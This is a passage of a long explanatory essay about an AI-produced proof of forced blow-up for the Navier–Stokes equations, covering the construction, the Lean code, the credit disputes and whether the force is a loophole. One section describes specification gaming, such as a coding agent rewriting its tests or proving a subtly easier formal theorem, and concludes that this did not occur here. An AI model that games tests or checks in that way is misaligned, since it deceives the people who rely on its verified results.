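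An infinite sum of such corrections need not converge. OpenAI therefore uses cutoffs to restrict each correction to a neighbourhood of the singular point, with smaller neighbourhoods for later corrections. Before the blow-up, only finitely many corrections are active near any given point. Closer to the singular point, more corrections are active, and the error falls faster than any power of $\tau$. OpenAI applies the cutoffs to a vector potential and takes its curl to get the velocity, which keeps the fluid exactly incompressible.

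Lei and Ren's first part ends with a smooth vortex that has the right growth. Its residual consists of the stress in the annulus plus a flat remainder. The remainder is harmless, but the stress is still enormous and must be removed before the residual can serve as a force.

### Pulses that carry the missing momentum

To remove it, OpenAI adds waves to the vortex. If $u_B$ and $p_B$ are the corrected vortex and its pressure, and $w$ and $\pi$ the velocity and pressure of the waves, then

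$$\mathcal R(u_B+w,\,p_B+\pi)=\mathcal R(u_B,p_B)+\mathcal L(w,\pi)+\nabla\cdot(w\otimes w).$$

The linear term $\mathcal L$ describes how the waves evolve as the vortex carries and stretches them. OpenAI chooses waves that evolve naturally in the vortex, so most of this term vanishes. The last term is quadratic in the waves, and its average can cancel the stress.

A wave that averages to zero can still transport momentum. Suppose the radial velocity around a ring is $a\cos\varphi$ and the velocity around the axis is $b\cos\varphi$. Each averages to zero, but their product averages to $ab/2$. If $a$ and $b$ are both positive, the fluid moving outwards spins faster than average and the fluid moving inwards spins slower, so angular momentum flows outwards without any net flow of fluid.

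The waves come in brief pulses, each confined to a complete ring around the axis. An exponentially small external force starts each pulse, and the vortex then amplifies it. Rotation in the annulus slows steeply with radius. Fluid that rotates slightly faster than its surroundings moves outwards, where the surroundings rotate even more slowly, so the difference grows and the fluid moves outwards faster. This feedback makes the pulse grow exponentially. Meanwhile, the shear from this uneven rotation winds up the pulse and shortens its wavelength, which strengthens viscous damping until the pulse dies away. Since OpenAI switches each pulse on and off while it is exponentially small, the switching causes only tiny errors.

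The pulses have to be strong, with a speed of about $\tau^{-1/2-h/2}$. At $\tau=10^{-6}$, this is 1,035 in the units of the table, nearly the speed of the vortex, and their wavelength is 0.00097, about the radius of the core. A clear separation between a large, slow vortex and small, fast waves appears only at times extremely close to the blow-up. This is fine for a proof, which is about the limit, but the usual picture of small ripples on a large vortex is misleading at any time one could hope to simulate.

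The pulses cannot produce every stress. Doubling a pulse's amplitude quadruples its momentum transport, and reversing its sign changes nothing, so each family of pulses carries momentum in one fixed direction only. OpenAI uses two families with directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, which can supply a stress

$$T=c_1v_1+c_2v_2\quad\text{with } c_1,c_2>0.$$

The required stress must lie in the cone between these two directions, and much of the paper's work on the vortex goes into ensuring this. For example, OpenAI adds a fine radial oscillation to the vortex. This hardly changes the velocity, but it substantially changes the shear, and the two directions depend on the shear. OpenAI also gives the vortex a slight upward bias, because the amplification would be too weak near the middle plane of an exactly symmetric vortex.

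Pulses that overlap would also interact with each other. To prevent this, OpenAI makes each pulse depend on two extra periodic variables, which act as coordinates on the surface of a torus, and gives pulses that would otherwise overlap separate patches of that surface. The proof then replaces the extra variables with rapidly changing functions of radius and time, so the pulses never occupy the same point at the same moment.

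Cancelling the average still leaves errors, such as the oscillating part of the quadratic term. OpenAI removes them by repeating a cycle of corrections infinitely many times. Some of the stress that remains at later stages points outside the cone. Lei and Ren explain that this part can be handled by keeping the original pulses and slightly adjusting their strength. Changing an amplitude from $a$ to $a+b$ changes its square by $2ab+b^2$, and the main part, $2ab$, can have either sign.

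Each cycle multiplies the bound on the error by $\tau^{h/10}$. With $h=0.005$, this lowers the bound by less than one per cent at $\tau=10^{-6}$, and it takes 2,000 cycles to gain one power of $\tau$. Differentiating the error loses powers of $\tau$, but the number lost doesn't grow with the number of cycles, so enough cycles make any chosen derivative as small as desired. The same method of shrinking cutoffs then turns the infinite sequence into one flow with a flat residual.

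### The force that remains

Near the singular point, the force is this flat residual. At the place and time where the speed becomes infinite, the force and all its derivatives are zero. The force behaves much like the function $e^{-1/x}$ near $x=0$.

The force is stronger elsewhere. At this stage of the construction, the vortex extends through a region of space and has always been spinning. OpenAI then multiplies it by smooth cutoffs in space and time, which changes the residual again. With the cutoffs, the fluid stays at rest for at least the first half of the time unit, and then the force spins it up. Later, the force also acts away from the singular point, at the edges where OpenAI cuts off the vortex. The force supplies all the fluid's energy, because the fluid starts at rest and viscosity can only remove energy.

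In the final collapse, the speed comes from the vortex's own motion. Bouzekri estimates that fluid moving inward towards the low pressure on the axis gains energy at a rate comparable to its loss to viscosity. The flat force near the singular point still contributes by starting the pulses. Without the momentum the pulses carry, the vortex would need a force that becomes infinite.

The flow exists only before time 1, and so far the force has been defined only there too, but the official statement requires a force for all later times. OpenAI shows that every derivative of the force approaches a limit as $t$ approaches 1. It then uses these limits as the coefficients of a Taylor-like series in time to extend the force smoothly past time 1, with cutoffs that make the force zero after time 2.

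### Checking C and D

The table compares the result with the official conditions.

| Requirement | C, all of space | D, periodic flow |
|---|---|---|
| Positive viscosity | holds for every $\nu>0$ | holds for every $\nu>0$ |
| Admissible initial velocity | zero | zero |
| Smooth force | yes, also at time 1 | yes, one shrunken copy per cube |
| Fading force | zero outside a bounded region and after time 2 | periodic, and zero after time 2 |
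| No smooth solution for all time | yes, if the energy must stay bounded | yes, if velocity and pressure must be periodic |

A force that vanishes outside a bounded region of space and time decays as fast as condition (5) requires. Suppose the force is zero wherever $|x|>R$ or $t>2$, and the size of a given derivative never exceeds $M$. Where the force acts, $1+|x|+t$ is at most $3+R$, so that derivative is at most $M(3+R)^K(1+|x|+t)^{-K}$ for every power $K$.

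The last row of the table rests on the lemma that compares OpenAI's flow with a hypothetical second flow $v$, which has the same force, also starts from rest, stays smooth forever and has bounded energy. Let $w=v-u$ be the difference between the two velocities and $\pi$ the difference between the pressures. The force cancels, and for viscosity 1,

$$\partial_t w+(v\cdot\nabla)w+(w\cdot\nabla)u=\Delta w-\nabla\pi.$$

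If one could multiply by $w$ and integrate over all of space without worrying about distant regions, the transport by $v$ and the pressure would drop out, and viscosity could only help. This would leave

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int|w|^2\,dx\;\le\;2\max_x|\nabla u|\int|w|^2\,dx.$$

The difference starts at zero, and before time 1 the gradient of $u$ is bounded, so the difference would stay at zero.

The energy of $v$ is bounded, but its derivatives and pressure might grow with distance. OpenAI therefore integrates over a large ball of radius $R$ with a soft edge and estimates everything that crosses the edge. The pressure needs the most care. OpenAI first shows that the velocities determine the pressure gradient. Any additional gradient would have to be a harmonic function, and the energy bound rules out every one except zero. The effects at the edge then disappear as $R$ grows.

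So $v$ equals $u$ at every time before 1 and cannot stay smooth, which proves C. The periodic case is easier because a cube whose opposite faces match has no boundary. If the pressure is periodic, its contribution integrates to zero, which proves D.

### The Lean version contains a different proof

OpenAI's Lean code, held in the repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*, proves both results. The repository's description identifies its two theorems for the Navier–Stokes equations with C and D. But in October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the code doesn't follow the written proof step by step. One small discrepancy is that Lemma 8.6 of the written proof bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a function on the auxiliary torus using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, whereas the corresponding Lean theorem uses $m+5$. The other is in the uniqueness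 argument, where the Lean code proves a different bound on the pressure crossing the edge of the ball, by a different method.

Neither discrepancy affects the truth of C or D, because Lean checked a complete proof of both theorems, even though some of its intermediate steps differ from the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the code doesn't verify the written proof, which people have to check separately. Lei and Ren's exposition does some of this checking by going through the construction in detail, but its main theorem stops at the blow-up and doesn't include the uniqueness argument. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch. OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have found two distinct proofs (*OpenAI’s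 approach to mathematics does not add up*). Neither outlet reports a correction to the paper.

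## Did the AI find the loophole, or was it given it?

OpenAI's language model didn't find the external force, although Howlett writes that "in a sense" it "found and exploited a loophole in the framing of the question." Whether the force is a loophole is arguable. Fefferman wrote the force into the problem in 2000, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa spent years working out how to use it, and OpenAI's staff gave the agents statements C and D, after which the agents found a proof.

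### What OpenAI gave its agents

On Tuesday 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August, and the rumour prompted its staff to try the model on all the open Millennium problems, along with some easier ones. Many copies of the model worked at once as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages with other agents in the same group.

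Staff gave different versions of each problem to different groups. For Navier–Stokes, they suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others. So no agent had to notice that the official wording allows a force.

One of the easier problems was blow-up for the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blow-up with no external force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. During the effort, they also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

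The group that succeeded received this kind of guidance and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours producing the Lean version. On Navier–Stokes alone, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

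On the morning of the announcement, Scientific American reported that OpenAI had finished the job with a single prompt, which is clearly wrong. Bubeck told Alpöge in a message that the model had needed "very little human input". TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck later confirmed the message was genuine. Buckmaster disputes Bubeck's description. He says he learned during a call with Bubeck that a whole team had been working on the problem, and that Codex had written even the prompt that OpenAI showed him.

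Both men could be right, because they are counting different kinds of contribution. Bubeck says that nobody on his team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. But the staff did a lot of management, even if it involved almost no mathematics. They chose the problems, divided up the agents, moved them when one problem looked promising and decided when the agents should pool their ideas.

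OpenAI mentions no Navier–Stokes group assigned to look specifically for a breakdown without a force, which is what most specialists wanted to find. This was a side effect of how OpenAI divided up the problem, since none of the four official statements asks specifically for such a breakdown. Agents working on C were free to attempt one, because zero is an admissible force, but they had no reason to make their task harder.

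The agents did therefore exploit the wording in a limited sense, since C permits a force without requiring one, and they used one. They may have decided this themselves, or a prompt may have suggested it. OpenAI's announcement describes the prompts but doesn't reproduce them. The agents had just shown that the Euler equations can break down without a force, so they were capable of working without one.

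### Who already knew about the forced route

Martínez-Zoroa had developed the basic techniques in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. At the time, the dominant approach was to simulate a likely blow-up on a computer and then prove the errors were too small to matter. Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers, which made him and Córdoba oddballs in the field, as Quanta Magazine puts it.

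Buckmaster took up their approach with Alpöge about a year before the announcement. He released a four-page statement with his and Alpöge's results, and eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) collects excerpts from the statement and the posts that followed. In the statement, Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made this line of attack possible and says that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He also says that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen the route through C and D themselves. By the summer of 2026, then, at least four mathematicians knew that the route was promising and were working on it.

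Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard on 6 September that OpenAI had a forced blow-up. He knew of almost nobody else working on the forced problem, and he argued that one doesn't arrive at it within a few days by giving a model the problem statement.

This argument isn't very convincing, because C and D are in the problem statement. Anyone who assigns all four versions will have some agents working on a problem that allows a force. It takes an expert to see that C is the promising one, but OpenAI had the resources to try all four.

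The rumour might still have contained a hint. OpenAI accepts that a rumour prompted its effort and that it later traced the rumour to Alpöge and Buckmaster. But Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI, who spent a weekend trying to trace the rumour, heard that in the original version Anthropic's model Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", along with the Hodge conjecture, another prize problem. Proving Navier–Stokes true would presumably mean proving A or B, so that version pointed in the wrong direction. The economist Kevin Bryan, however, wrote that OpenAI had its AI pursue a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". eChai Ventures reproduces both posts. Neither is strong evidence, because Glazer's information was second-hand and Bryan doesn't say where his came from.

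Buckmaster's first email to OpenAI didn't start the effort. He sent it on Thursday 3 September, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and counting back 88 hours from 5 September puts the first agents at work by the morning of Wednesday 2 September at the latest. The email also didn't describe his method.

More awkwardly, Buckmaster recalls hearing on the call that OpenAI had begun with the unforced problem. OpenAI mentions the two pairs of statements together and gives no separate starting times. If staff assigned all four statements at the outset, the forced route needs no further explanation, but if they added C and D a day or two later, one would want to know why. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit wants mathematicians to demand that OpenAI document which agents and training data it used, what the prompts were and when it sent them. Dated prompts would probably show whether staff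 added C and D later, and why. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts.

The agents could also have learned about the forced route by reading. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and the agents had their stored copy of the internet. OpenAI doesn't say whether they read these papers. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the two mathematicians' work, yet the section on previous work in OpenAI's proof mentions neither of them. It does cite Albritton, Brué and Colombo, who constructed two distinct flows, of Leray's blurrier kind, that both start from rest under the same force. That force is singular at the initial time, so it would not qualify for the prize, but it is another published example of choosing a force to cause a failure in the equations.

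People who had seen both proofs gave different accounts of how similar they were. At OpenAI's press briefing, Bubeck said the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, as Howlett reported that day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. After a first look, Alpöge thought OpenAI's proof was closer to another Euler proof he and Buckmaster had than to the one they had published.

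These remarks can be reconciled. OpenAI used the same strategy of designing a force to suit the flow, but its collapsing vortex is a different mechanism from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's layers. Buckmaster and Alpöge say they built on the earlier programme. It is reasonable to guess that OpenAI's agents did too, but nobody has shown it. Either way, leaving Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa out of the paper was a serious omission, because their work had made the forced problem worth attacking.

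The agents' contribution was still very large. The published layered constructions contained neither the vortex nor the pulses that keep the force smooth at full viscosity. Even the Euler proof that staff showed the agents came from other agents.

The dispute over data matters here only because OpenAI might have got the forced approach from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, which they had put into Codex throughout their project. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts and got no answer, but he says he isn't accusing anyone. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, and it recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it told the New York Times that Buckmaster's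 Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The pair had chosen the forced route long before those two months, so the denial doesn't cover their whole project. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the route, so OpenAI could have learned of it without the drafts.

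### Whether "loophole" is the right word

A loophole is usually a gap that the author of a rule overlooked. The prize problem did have one, because its periodic versions left out a condition on the pressure until an erratum corrected the omission.

The external force is different because Fefferman included it deliberately. He named it in C and D and wrote a condition for which forces qualify. He also showed no sign of feeling outwitted when OpenAI announced its proof. He told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. He said this before Constantin and colleagues had shown how much OpenAI's construction depends on its force, so he may have shared the common assumption that the force mattered little.

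That assumption is the best argument for Howlett's word "loophole". Fefferman included the force deliberately, but apparently few people expected it to make the problem easier in a way that leaves the unforced question open. C contains a loophole if the word can mean a deliberate clause with an unforeseen consequence. But Howlett himself describes Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa focusing entirely on this part of the equations for several years, which is hard to reconcile with the remark that the model found it.

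The phrase "found and exploited" also suggests what AI researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task as written but doesn't do what its designers wanted. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, discusses such "task loopholes" in AI evaluations and warns that a test's scoring must capture what the evaluator intended. Howlett doesn't explicitly make this comparison, and NIST is writing about evaluations in general.

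The comparison works if Fefferman's text is the scoring rule and the specialists are the evaluators. OpenAI's theorem fully satisfies the problem as Fefferman wrote it, but many specialists had wanted something else.

The agents were given the loophole, because OpenAI's staff asked them for a proof of statement C or D, and they proved both. They also had to solve a very hard open problem, whereas a coding agent that rewrites its tests avoids the work. OpenAI was open about the force, saying in its announcement that the fluid "has a smooth force applied to it" and naming the two statements it had proved.

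The Lean code offered a better opportunity for real specification gaming. Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem exactly as typed, but people still have to confirm that the typed theorem means what mathematicians intended, as Quanta Magazine points out. An agent under pressure to produce a verified result could prove a subtly easier theorem instead. This did not happen here, since even Bastounis and colleagues, who criticise the code for departing from the paper, agree that it establishes the theorem.

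## Is the unforced problem the real one?

The unforced problem is the more fundamental of the two because one can choose only how the fluid starts, whereas someone who designs a force can steer the fluid at every moment up to the blow-up. Both sides usually appeal to real fluids, but that is a weaker argument because neither version of the problem describes one.

### Where the specialists stand

Luis Silvestre argues most firmly that the forced problem is not the real one. He told Howlett that OpenAI's proof settles the prize question but leaves open "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations". In his view, Constantin and colleagues essentially proved that the forced version "was different from the problem we really wanted to solve." Before their theorem, specialists could still hope that someone would remove the force from OpenAI's example.

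Martínez-Zoroa confirmed that most other groups "were specifically considering the scenario without a force." He had spent years on the forced problem himself, so his account is good evidence of what specialists were trying to solve, though it doesn't show that they were right to prefer the unforced problem. Howlett also objects that OpenAI's external force is "very contrived".

Terence Tao saw the two problems as closer together. On the night of 7 September, before OpenAI's announcement, he wrote that mathematicians widely expected that a smooth force could cause a blow-up, and that "it should even be possible to do without the forcing term." He seems to have regarded the unforced blow-up as a harder goal in the same line of research.

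Córdoba is the main defender of including the force. "To have the force makes complete sense," he told Howlett, because every fluid we know of is under some kind of external force. He also told the Spanish news agency EFE that the millennium problem is solved and that he felt something between disappointment and joy, according to Onda Cero's *Qué es Navier-Stokes, el problema del milenio que ha resuelto la IA*. Silvestre agrees that the prize problem is solved but disagrees with Córdoba about how much the answer matters.

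Fefferman's view is less clear. He welcomed the proof in Quanta Magazine and expressed no reservation about the force, which is strong evidence that his rules allow a designed force. But he left out walls because he thought the fluid alone should be responsible for a singularity, and that reasoning favours a blow-up without a force.

Journalists have also described the problem both with and without an external force. In June, Howlett (2026), in *Humans and AI race to 'blow up' math's toughest equations*, asked readers to imagine a snapshot of a river that records the position and velocity of every droplet. The conservation laws then determine everything that happens next. That description excludes a force designed to suit the flow. Quanta Magazine's September article, by contrast, presents the prize problem as asking what can happen under a smooth force.

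Some mathematicians care more about the methods than about either answer. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably provide "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids", and eventually better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. A forced proof could help with that as much as an unforced one, if people can learn from it. Gómez-Serrano thinks OpenAI's proof could help the field after some serious rewriting. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that so far it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Both criticisms are about how the proof is written, and an unforced proof could be just as hard to understand.

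### Realism doesn't settle it

Real fluids are under forces, but they also have walls and surfaces. The prize problem has neither, so Córdoba's argument would count against that simplification too. Specialists accept it anyway. Quanta Magazine credits Thomas Hou and Guo Luo with a groundbreaking result from 2013, in which a frictionless fluid blows up in a cylinder when its top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. If realism were the test, specialists should have preferred this problem, because a fluid in a cylinder is far more realistic than one that fills all of space. But nobody treated the result as an answer to the problem without walls.

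The opposing argument fails for the same reason. The unforced problem is also unrealistic, since no real fluid is endless and free of outside forces, and none reaches infinite speed. Howlett reports that mathematicians find the forced version less interesting because it is disconnected from reality, but that objection would count against the unforced version too.

The two problems are better compared by how much freedom they allow. In the unforced problem, one chooses only the velocity at a single instant, and the equations determine what follows. In the forced problem, one also chooses the force at every point and every later instant. Any flow solves the equations with some force, so the forced problem would be trivial if the force didn't have to be smooth. Smoothness is a severe restriction, as the length of OpenAI's proof suggests, but one can still influence the flow after it starts.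 The unforced problem deserves to be called the main one because it is about what the equations do by themselves.

Still, there is a better case for including the force than the one Córdoba made. A force makes blow-up easier to prove but smoothness harder, so a proof of smoothness under every admissible force would have been stronger and more useful than one for unforced flows. Engineers deal with pumps and propellers, and researchers who simulate turbulence usually keep pushing the fluid because viscosity would otherwise bring it to rest. They would have liked a guarantee that covers every smooth force. OpenAI proved that no such guarantee exists, which is important whether or not unforced flows can blow up.

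### Gravity cannot set this fluid moving

Córdoba's argument sounds most natural when one thinks of gravity, which Howlett and Quanta Magazine both give as an example. But in a fluid that fills all of space, the pressure absorbs gravity, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the force is the gradient of some function, so that $f=-\nabla\phi$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\partial_t u+(u\cdot\nabla)u &= -\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla\phi\\
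&= -\nabla(p+\phi)+\nu\,\Delta u.
\end{aligned}
$$

With $q=p+\phi$ as the new pressure, these become the unforced equations. The force therefore changes the pressure but not the velocity. A fluid that starts at rest stays at rest, with $u=0$ and $p=-\phi$.

For uniform gravity of strength $g$, with $z$ measured upward, $\phi=gz$ and the pressure divided by the density is $-gz$ plus a constant. The pressure therefore increases with depth, by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of water. The upward push from the pressure balances the weight of each parcel of fluid, so nothing moves.

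An energy calculation by Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, confirms that no other flow is possible in a periodic fluid or in a closed container whose walls hold the fluid still. The rate at which a force supplies energy is the integral of $f\cdot u$. If $f=-\nabla\phi$, integration by parts gives

$$\int f\cdot u\,dx=-\int\nabla\phi\cdot u\,dx=\int\phi\,(\nabla\cdot u)\,dx=0,$$

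because the fluid is incompressible. A force that supplies no energy cannot set a resting fluid in motion.

Cao and colleagues point out that in the periodic case, the argument requires $\phi$ to be periodic. The function $gz$ isn't, since it keeps rising from one cube to the next. The corrected official wording requires a periodic pressure, which cannot balance uniform gravity. The whole fluid then falls with velocity $-gt$, leaving each cube through the bottom and entering the next through the top. Its speed grows steadily but stays finite at every moment, so gravity doesn't produce a blow-up here either.

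Gravity does move real water. A river flows downhill because it has a free surface, where the air fixes the pressure, so the pressure cannot adjust to balance the weight. Gravity also moves fluids whose density varies. Alpöge and Buckmaster use equations for a buoyant fluid, in which warm fluid is lighter and rises. They absorb the uniform part of gravity into the pressure, leaving only the effect of temperature differences. The fluid in the prize problem has constant density and no free surface, so gravity cannot move it in either of these ways.

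One can isolate the part of a force that does affect the motion by taking the curl, which measures how strongly a field swirls around each point and is zero for every gradient. If $\omega=\nabla\times u$ is the swirl of the velocity, called the vorticity, the curl of the equations is

$$\partial_t\omega+(u\cdot\nabla)\omega=(\omega\cdot\nabla)u+\nu\,\Delta\omega+\nabla\times f.$$

The pressure has disappeared, and gravity would too. Quanta Magazine's other example, a propeller, is much better because its force would remain. A propeller pushes harder in some places than in others beside them, which makes the fluid turn. But people switch a propeller on and choose its speed without calculating the exact flow it will have to sustain near a future singularity.

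### A force that stops early would solve the unforced problem too

One could defend the force as a way of preparing the flow, much as coffee keeps moving after someone stirs it and takes out the spoon. If OpenAI's force worked like that, the same example would also answer the unforced question, and the dispute would be over.

To see why, suppose that a flow blows up at time $T$ and that its force is zero from some earlier time $t_0$ onwards. Start a new clock at $t_0$ and define

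$$v(x,s)=u(x,t_0+s),\qquad 0\le s<T-t_0.$$

Then $v$ satisfies

$$\partial_s v+(v\cdot\nabla)v=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta v,\qquad \nabla\cdot v=0,$$

with the pressure read on the new clock too. Its initial velocity is $u(x,t_0)$, which is smooth because the blow-up is still in the future. So $v$ is an unforced flow that starts smooth and reaches infinite speed at $s=T-t_0$.

For a periodic flow, this would disprove statement B directly. In all of space, the velocity at $t_0$ may fade too slowly at large distances to satisfy the official condition on initial velocities. The result would still be an unforced blow-up from a smooth flow with finite energy, which is what the specialists wanted. Tao's 2011 work suggests that the rate of fading matters little for unforced flows.

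It follows that if a flow blows up at time $T$ only because of its force, the force must be nonzero at times before $T$ that are arbitrarily close to $T$. The force must also have a part that isn't a gradient, since otherwise the pressure could absorb it and the flow would again be unforced.

OpenAI's flow meets this requirement simply because its velocity is always zero outside a bounded region. Viscosity immediately makes the velocity of an unforced flow real analytic in space, so it cannot vanish outside a bounded region unless the fluid is at rest. OpenAI's force must therefore act during every interval in which the fluid moves, if only to stop the motion from spreading outwards. This containment is presumably not essential. Constantin and colleagues took up the harder question of whether the force is needed near the singular point.

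The timing argument gives no lower limit on the force's strength, and a flat force like OpenAI's becomes vanishingly weak near the singular point.

 

### Blow-up forces close to every force

Cao and colleagues proved that, for any viscosity, deadline $T$ and smooth initial velocity, the smooth forces that make the flow break down by the deadline are dense. This means that there is such a force arbitrarily close to every smooth force. The theorem holds both in all of space and for periodic flows, and it covers forces that satisfy the official conditions. It might seem to weaken the charge that OpenAI's force is contrived, because it sounds as if many other forces have the same effect.

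Everything depends on the meaning of "close". Cao and colleagues measure the size of a force, and hence the distance between two forces, with the norm

$$\|f\|_{L^1_tH^s_x}=\int_0^\infty\Big(\int(1+|\xi|^2)^s\,|\hat f(\xi,t)|^2\,d\xi\Big)^{1/2}dt.$$

To compute the norm, we split the force at each instant into waves, where $\hat f(\xi,t)$ is the strength of the wave with wavenumber $\xi$. Short waves have large wavenumbers. We square the strengths, multiply them by a weight, add them up and take the square root, then add up the results over all time. For periodic flows, a sum over waves replaces the inner integral. A larger $s$ gives more weight to fine detail. With $s=0$ all wavelengths have equal weight, and with $s=1$ the norm also includes the steepness of the force. Values in between correspond to a fraction of a derivative.

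Blow-up forces are dense in this norm if $s<1/2$. For a fluid that starts at rest, they are not dense if $s\ge1/2$. For other initial velocities, Cao and colleagues leave the case $s\ge1/2$ open.

They prove density by inserting a tiny copy of OpenAI's blow-up into the given flow:

1. Take a flow that stays smooth past the deadline, and pick a point in it and a small number $\varepsilon$. (If the flow already breaks down by the deadline, there is nothing to do.)
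2. Shrink OpenAI's flow to $\varepsilon$ times its width and $\varepsilon^2$ times its duration, and time it to blow up at $T$. For the equations to hold at the same viscosity, its speed must increase by a factor $1/\varepsilon$ and its force by $1/\varepsilon^3$.
3. Just before the copy starts, bring the given flow to rest in a small ball around the chosen point. Cao and colleagues keep the fluid incompressible in the same way as OpenAI, by cutting off a vector potential. This requires an extra smooth force.
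4. Put the shrunken blow-up in the region of still fluid. The two flows never overlap, so they don't affect each other, and one can simply add the forces.

The new flow has the same initial velocity as the old one and is identical to it until $2\varepsilon^2$ before the deadline. The same method works in a closed container, away from the walls.

The threshold comes from counting powers of $\varepsilon$. The force is $\varepsilon^{-3}$ times stronger. It occupies $\varepsilon^3$ times the volume, which contributes $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ after the square root. Taking $s$ derivatives contributes $\varepsilon^{-s}$, and the shorter duration contributes $\varepsilon^2$. The product is

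$$\varepsilon^{-3}\cdot\varepsilon^{3/2}\cdot\varepsilon^{-s}\cdot\varepsilon^{2}=\varepsilon^{1/2-s},$$

which goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ shrinks only if $s<1/2$. The table gives the leading behaviour, with OpenAI's original force as 1 in each column.

| Width, $\varepsilon$ | Duration | Peak force | Norm, $s=0$ | Norm, $s=1/2$ | Norm, $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{6}$ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
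| $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{12}$ | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{18}$ | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

This calculation shows only that the tiny copies don't get close to zero when $s\ge1/2$. To rule out every other blow-up force near zero, Cao and colleagues use an established theorem about small forces. If a fluid starts at rest and the force's norm with $s=1/2$ is below a certain constant times the viscosity, the flow stays smooth forever.

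### Dense doesn't mean likely

A dense set can still be a negligible part of the whole. Fractions are dense on the number line, because there is one between any two numbers, but a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a fraction. Cao and colleagues don't assign probabilities to forces, so their theorem cannot show that blow-up forces are typical.

These forces are also not close to the original in an everyday sense. In the table's first row, the peak force is a million times that of OpenAI's original, although the norm with $s=0$ is only a tenth as large. Measured by the greatest difference in strength, the new forces move further from the given force as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The threshold also depends on how one adds up the strength over time. In all of space, squaring the strength at each instant before adding lowers the threshold from $1/2$ to $-1/2$.

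There is also a physical limit to how far the flow can be shrunk. If OpenAI's original flow were a metre wide, reducing the $s=0$ norm by a factor of 100,000 would require a copy $10^{-10}$ metres wide, about the size of an atom. The equations stop describing a real fluid at scales well above that.

The theorem doesn't make the force any less contrived, because every new blow-up force it provides contains a miniature of OpenAI's. Another result by Cao and colleagues doesn't make the force less contrived either. They vary OpenAI's example in infinitely many independent ways. One can add a small eddy to the flow, let it disappear before the blow-up, and calculate the change in the force that makes the equations hold. This gives plenty of suitable forces, but one still has to calculate each to fit its flow. They also note that this doesn't give a range of nearby flows that all blow up under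 one fixed force.

Suppose a computer simulation divides space into a grid and uses only the average velocity and average force in each cell. Cao and colleagues show that the miniature blow-up can be hidden inside a single cell without changing any of these averages at any time before the blow-up. This works even for several fixed grids at once. The simulation would get the same data whether the flow stays smooth or breaks down. This gives Córdoba's side some support, since nobody knows the forces on a real fluid in unlimited detail. But the result is no reason to distrust ordinary simulations, because the hidden force would have to be an extremely intense miniature of OpenAI's.

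For the unforced problem, the order of the choices matters most. Cao and colleagues start with any initial velocity and then find a force that makes the flow break down. The specialists' question is whether any initial velocity leads to a breakdown when the force is first fixed at zero. Cao and colleagues state that their constructions don't classify the initial velocities that break down under a fixed force.

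## Can the force be removed from OpenAI's construction?

Constantin and colleagues proved in September 2026 that the force can't be removed if the flow keeps both its growth rates and its exactly symmetric core. But their proof requires exact symmetry, and in any unforced flow that kept OpenAI's pulses, the core would be slightly asymmetric. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against an unforced version of the method than Scientific American's article suggests.

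### What the theorem assumes

Constantin and colleagues place the suspected singularity at the origin at time 0. They set the viscosity to 1 and study the flow only inside a ball of radius 1 during the last unit of time before time 0. The velocity has components $u_r$ away from the axis, $u_\theta$ around it (the swirl) and $u_z$ along it.

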